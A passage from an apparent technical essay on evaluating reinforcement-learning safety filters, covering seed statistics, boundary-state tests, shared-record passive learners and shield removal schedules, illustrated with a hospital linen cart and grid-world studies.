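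The usual interval is the mean plus or minus t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation across seeds and t is 2.78 for five seeds. It works badly when one run fails. Suppose five filter-trained carts fall on 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 36% of trips. The mean is 10%, and the interval runs from −8% to 28%, although a negative fall rate is impossible. A bootstrap interval avoids this by drawing five scores at random from the five, with repeats allowed, thousands of times and calculating the mean of each draw. Its weakness here is that about a third of the draws leave out the cart that falls on 36% of trips. With so few seeds, a study should simply list every score.

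Safety studies should be careful with averages designed to ignore unusual runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of runs before averaging. It is useful for comparing returns because one lucky seed can't decide the result. But if two of eight carts fall on every trip and the other six never fall, the interquartile mean of their fall rates is zero, because it leaves out the two carts the hospital most needs to know about. The ordinary mean is 0.25.

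Running both methods with the same seeds can narrow the confidence interval for the difference between their scores. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* used 50 shared seeds, subtracted one method's score from the other's for each seed, and bootstrapped the differences. The gain may be small in studies of filters, because two runs with the same seed start with identical networks but their data diverge at the filter's first intervention, usually early in training. If the final scores end up uncorrelated, pairing the seeds does no harm, but the study needs as many seeds as it would without pairing.

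## Giving the compared agents the same experience

Two carts can train for the same number of steps, with the same settings and seeds, and still learn from very different states. Suppose one trains behind a filter and approaches the stairs 5,000 times, while the other trains without a filter, falls a few hundred times, and then switches to the back corridor. If the filtered cart later brakes more reliably with the filter removed, the reason could be the filter's corrections or the extra practice near the stairs.

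Coverage, meaning which states an agent visits in training and how often, can change a policy's safety even without a filter. In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) trained two deep Q-learning agents to cross a small grid without slipping into lava. The agents differed only in where their training episodes began. One always started from the same state, and its policy failed the safety test from 51 of the grid's 196 states. The other started from random states, and its policy was safe from every state where safety was possible. The 51 may include states from which no policy could be safe, and the comparison covers only one policy of each kind. Still, a filter could produce a similar difference just by sending an agent to more varied states.

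An evaluator can equalize experience in the test, in the recorded training data, or in the number of visits near the boundary.

### Starting every agent near the boundary

The cheapest control puts every frozen policy into the same states, close to where the filter would act, and compares the first action each one proposes. The filter runs silently and judges the proposals. For a set of start states, let b(t) be the share in which the filter would change the first action of an agent trained under condition t:

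b(t) = average over the start states of 1[aᵠ ≠ a].

Suppose the evaluator starts each linen cart at 500 positions between 0.2 and 1 metre from the line, facing the stairs. The filter would correct the filter-trained cart in 40 of them and the unfiltered baseline in 200, so the fractions corrected are b(filter) = 0.08 and b(none) = 0.40. On ordinary trips, the two carts might have the same number of violations, because the baseline takes the back corridor and rarely goes near the stairs. Starting both carts near the stairs removes that difference.

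This test needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, plus one network evaluation and one filter calculation per state. Choosing the states takes more thought, because the test favours the filter-trained agent if they all come from that agent's own runs. The evaluator should therefore choose them independently of both agents.

If the evaluator has a control barrier function h, they can sample states near the safety boundary by choosing ones where h is small. Otherwise, they can use a search to find boundary states. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines these as states where safety is still possible but a wrong action can make a violation inevitable. Its search algorithm plays the video game Super Mario Bros. and backtracks whenever the character dies. The boundary states are the points on the final route where it had to backtrack. Replaying the recorded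 actions then puts any agent in the same state, so the game doesn't have to support arbitrary start states.

Each agent played on for 40 steps from these states, ten times per test. The safest agent, which had only two actions, failed 10% of the time, and the agent with the most actions failed 38% of the time. None of them had trained behind a filter. The least safe agent did best at the early boundary states, which it had explored the most, so a good score near the boundary can also reflect practice there.

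If a model of the environment is available, the evaluator can rank states by how much the decision matters. Pranger and colleagues calculate e(s, a), the highest probability of staying safe that any policy can achieve after taking action a in state s. A state's rank is the largest difference between two actions:

rank(s) = max over a, a′ of [e(s, a) − e(s, a′)].

At the top of the stairs, braking might leave a 0.99 chance of staying safe and full speed only 0.05, so the state's rank is the difference, 0.94. In the laundry room, every action leaves the same chance, so the rank is 0. The method queries the policy in the highest-ranked states, fixes those decisions in the model and recalculates the ranks. On the lava grid, 33 queries were enough to classify all 196 states. The model can also be used to find states where a violation is unavoidable, which an evaluator should leave out because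 no training could have helped there.

An agent can have a low b(t) because it is cautious everywhere. A cart that always commands 0.1 metres per second passes the test at the stairs without having learned anything about them. The start states should come in pairs, such as one facing the stairs and one facing an open corridor where full speed is safe, because an agent that has learned the constraint slows down only at the stairs.

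There is good evidence that networks spread a lesson from one state to others in this way. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, studied Craftax, a game in which the action "descend" works only on a staircase. In agents trained without a mask, the probability of choosing it on a staircase fell from 1/43, or about 0.023, to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. The action had been useless in the states the agents had visited so far, and the shared network carried that lesson over to the staircase. For a simplified policy, they prove that the probability of such an action a in a state s* that the agent has not yet visited obeys

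π(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n,

where n is the number of actions and K grows with every update that carries over. With 43 actions, K = 5.5 is enough to push the probability below 0.0001.

The first action alone doesn't show whether a policy is safe, because a filter may correct a requested action that would have done no harm, and a cart that brakes correctly at first may accelerate a second later. After recording the first action, the evaluator should let the policy keep running and count violations. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) warns that tests near boundary states may miss safety problems in more complex environments, so these tests should supplement ordinary test episodes.

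Published tests with the filter off have mostly used ordinary episodes, such as Yang and colleagues' 1,000 random environments, so comparing filter-trained agents at chosen boundary states is still only a proposal. This comparison could help show whether early punishment or missing experience explains the informed agents' poor results in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. If snakes placed at the same crossings choose well at early crossings but badly at those just before a crash, missing experience is the more likely cause.

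### Training two learners on one record

Agents tested from the same start states still trained on different data. To equalize the data, a researcher can record the state, requested action, executed action, next state and reward at each step while one agent trains behind its filter. A second learner can then train from that record under a different recording rule, because the record contains enough to construct the naive, safe-action or correction-penalty version of each step. The states, their order and the executed actions stay the same, and only the way each correction is presented to the learner changes.

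The second learner needs no simulator or filter during training, because the record already contains their outputs. The algorithm must be off-policy, which rules out PPO. Krasowski and colleagues compared recording rules, but each of their agents collected its own data, so this design is also a proposal.

Its main weakness is that learning from another agent's data is hard. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) paired two agents with identical networks and algorithms on 57 Atari games. The active agent learned from its own play as usual. The passive agent trained on the same batches in the same order, and played only when the researchers tested it. The two differed only in their random initial weights, yet the passive agent generally did much worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in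 more than 75% of states, on average.

Different starting weights explained only part of the problem. In another experiment, the researchers copied a partly trained agent, stopped training the original, and trained the copy on data that the original continued to collect. The copy began with the same weights and often played very well at first, but its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games.

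They argue that the active agent rarely takes actions it rates as poor, so the record contains little data on them. The passive network has to guess their values, and overestimating one such action can be enough to ruin its play. An active agent would try the action, see the bad result and correct the estimate. When the active agent explored more randomly, the passive agent came closer to matching it. Giving the passive agent the active agent's own learning targets helped only a little.

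A filter widens this gap in the data because the record contains no executed unsafe actions. Under the safe-action rule, even the agent that collected the data has this problem, like the cliff agent whose table started at 10.

A second learner's poor filter-off score could come from the recording rule or from passive learning. Training two passive learners on the same record, one with the original rule and one with the new rule, can separate these two causes.

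| Learner | Collects its own data? | Recording rule | Violations per episode, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | Yes | Naive | 0.30 |
| Passive learner A | No | Naive | 0.50 |
| Passive learner B | No | Correction penalty | 0.35 |

Comparing learner B with the original agent suggests that the penalty raised violations by 0.05. Comparing learner B with learner A shows that the penalty lowered violations by 0.15, so passive learning had raised them by 0.20. Each passive learner needs several seeds, because small differences in initial weights can produce quite different policies.

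Even this comparison has limits. If both passive learners fail, we can't conclude much about the rule from their scores. If the penalty helps a passive learner, it might help an active one less, because an active learner also changes which states it visits.

Letting the learners collect some of their own data makes them more competent, but their experience is then less closely matched. Ostrovski and colleagues found that 10% to 20% of self-generated data substantially reduced the performance gap, and that an even mix eliminated it. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the same problem in 31 tasks, using agents that learn a model of the environment and train their policies inside it. Passive agents again did worse overall, and 10% of self-generated data restored most of the lost performance. Collecting extra data only when the agent met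 unfamiliar states cut the average share of self-generated data to about 6%.

A reasonable compromise for a filter study would be to give both passive learners 10% of their own data, collected behind the same filter, and to report how often each came near the boundary. The shared record should also cover all of training. Chen and colleagues found that passive agents did even worse when trained on only the second half of the record, by which point the active agent was already skilled. Passive agents did better when the recorded agent explored more widely.

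A broad record doesn't ensure that a network learns where an action is allowed. Zabounidis and colleagues trained agents behind a mask, with and without also having them predict which actions the mask would allow. In Craftax, their largest network trained with the mask alone scored 45.6 with the mask and −0.9 without it. The network's internal activity was nearly the same in states where an action was allowed and states where it wasn't, with a correlation of about 0.8 or higher. Adding the prediction task reduced the correlation to about 0.4. The agent then scored 43.2 without the true mask, close to the 43.9 of an agent trained with no mask.

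Each agent in that experiment collected its own data, so the experiment isn't a shared-record control. The agent that scored 43.2 also used its own predictions as a substitute mask, so its score describes a policy with a learned filter. Most blocked actions in the game are also useless rather than unsafe. Still, the result suggests that an agent can train for a long time behind a filter without learning to recognize when the filter would act.

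### Matching visits near the boundary

Another option is to let each agent collect its own data but equalize how often the agents come near the boundary. If the unfiltered baseline gets as much practice at the stairs as the filter-trained cart and becomes equally safe, coverage is enough to explain the cart's safety. If the filter-trained cart is still safer, something else about the filter probably contributed, such as the consequences it attached to unsafe requests.

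Counting separate approaches to the line matches the agents' experience better than the simplest measure, which counts steps spent within, say, 1 metre of it. A filtered cart that keeps requesting full speed may creep toward the line for 300 steps, while an unfiltered cart covers the same metre in ten steps and falls. Matching steps would then give the unfiltered cart 30 approaches for every one of the filtered cart's. It is also better to sort approaches by the cart's distance and speed when it enters the region, so that slow approaches aren't treated as equivalent to fast ones.

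A researcher could run the control in three steps:

1. Train the filtered agent and count its approaches in each category.
2. Train the unfiltered agent, starting some episodes near the boundary to fill the categories where it has too few approaches.
3. Test both agents without the filter, from ordinary start states and from the matched boundary states.

Starting some of the baseline's training episodes near the stairs leaves it less time to practice the rest of the route. If a fifth of its training steps follow such starts, it has a fifth less time to learn how to reach the stairs from the laundry room. Training it for longer would restore that practice, but the agents would no longer have the same total number of training steps. The study should therefore report success as well as violations, and include a baseline trained without the extra starts.

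Chen and colleagues checked coverage in a maze task by dividing the floor into cells and counting how often each cell appeared in the training data. The median count was 650 along the active agent's final route, but 54.5 and 37 along the routes of two agents trained on the same data, so those two agents were steering into places the data barely covered. A filter study could make the same counts for each agent and look for gaps near the boundary.

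No filter study seems to have matched visits, although the lava-grid experiment shows that changing the start states alone can affect safety. The matched comparison also tests a narrower claim than the ordinary one. Suppose the filter-trained cart has 0.20 fewer violations per episode than the ordinary baseline, but only 0.05 fewer than the matched one. Most of the benefit then appears to come from coverage. An engineer who trains with the filter still gets the full reduction of 0.20, but has less reason to believe that the cart learned the constraint from the filter.

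### Removing the shield during training

A different approach is to switch the filter off partway through training, which gives the filter-trained agent the experience it missed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* tried this in six grid-based tasks where the agent can't observe its exact situation. The tasks included crossing a maze of traps, travelling with limited fuel, collecting rocks that might be dangerous, and avoiding or catching moving robots. The shield masked unsafe actions using a partial model that listed the possible moves but not their probabilities.

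The main experiments used REINFORCE, a simple on-policy algorithm, for 5,000 episodes. In two of the training conditions, the researchers kept the shield for 1,000 episodes, then either removed it at once or gradually lowered the probability p of applying it from 1 to 0. The table shows violations averaged over the six tasks.

| Training | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
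| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

The paper's caption labels these figures as violations per episode, but they must be total counts, because the same caption says an episode can contain at most one violation. In the first column, the unshielded agents had a violation in 3,153 of 5,000 episodes, or 63%. The paper doesn't make clear how many episodes the second column covers, so those counts can't be converted to rates. If every condition had the same number of episodes, sudden removal halved the violations after learning, and gradual removal cut them by a factor of about 200.

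The suddenly released agents had all their violations in the 4,000 episodes after removal, a rate of 47%. Even if the unshielded agents had a violation in every one of their first 1,000 episodes, their rate over the next 4,000 was at least 54%. So the agents that began behind the shield were somewhat safer over the same period, but their 47% rate suggests they had learned little caution by the time the shield came off.

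The released agents kept learning, with penalties as large as 1,000 points in some tasks, so the final counts also reflect up to 4,000 episodes of practice after the shield's removal began. Guerrier and colleagues' third robot also learned to avoid its obstacle only as the filter was phased out. With gradual removal, the shield still prevented some violations while p was above zero, so the count of 27 violations during learning partly reflects its remaining protection.

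Testing a copy of the policy saved at episode 1,000 without the shield would show what it had learned by then. Testing further copies, saved at regular intervals, would show how quickly later practice improved it. A fair baseline for each copy is an agent that never had a shield but has had the same amount of unshielded practice. For example, the suddenly released agent at episode 5,000 has had 4,000 unshielded episodes, so its baseline is the never-shielded agent at episode 4,000.

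Even that comparison would leave the shielded agent with more total experience. In the trap maze, a random policy crashed after about 12 steps without the shield, but lasted about 47 steps and reached the goal with it. At those rates, 1,000 shielded episodes give an agent about 47,000 steps of practice, including many examples of success. The paper attributes the released agents' higher rewards to their earlier experience of reaching the goal. That experience could make them better at the task, and so less likely to wander into traps, without teaching them which actions the shield had blocked.

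Some studies instead introduce the shield gradually. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021), agents trained this way earned more reward over the first 100 episodes than agents trained without such a schedule. The paper's shield learns what is unsafe from the agent's own violations, so an agent that later behaves safely without the shield could also have learned to do so from those early violations.

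### Giving an unshielded agent the shield's information

A shield also contains knowledge about the environment, and an agent might benefit from that knowledge without having its actions blocked. The partial-observability study partly controlled for this by giving some unshielded agents a state estimate from the same partial model as the shield. The estimate is the set of positions the agent could be in, given everything it has seen and done.

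The estimate helped agents learn faster, but the shield helped more. Unshielded agents with the estimate still made unsafe choices. In one example from the trap maze, an agent knew from the estimate that it was in one of two columns, but not which one. Moving south was much better in one column and risked a collision in the other. The agent had to decide whether the risk was worth taking, and it moved south twice and hit a trap.

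This control is only partial because the estimate doesn't identify the blocked actions. In a test reported in an appendix, the researchers therefore gave an unshielded agent its observation, the state estimate and the shield's current list of allowed actions. On the trap maze, this agent still earned much less reward than a shielded agent that received only the raw observation, so the shield's advantage in that task evidently came from more than the information it could provide.

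But the shielded agent kept its shield on in this comparison, so its higher reward includes the effect of the shield's direct protection. To measure what each agent learned, the researchers would have to remove the shield from one and the list of allowed actions from the other, ideally after training both to cope without the list. A silent filter that only computes a penalty is easier to test, because its information reaches the agent through the reward, so nothing has to be removed from the policy's input.
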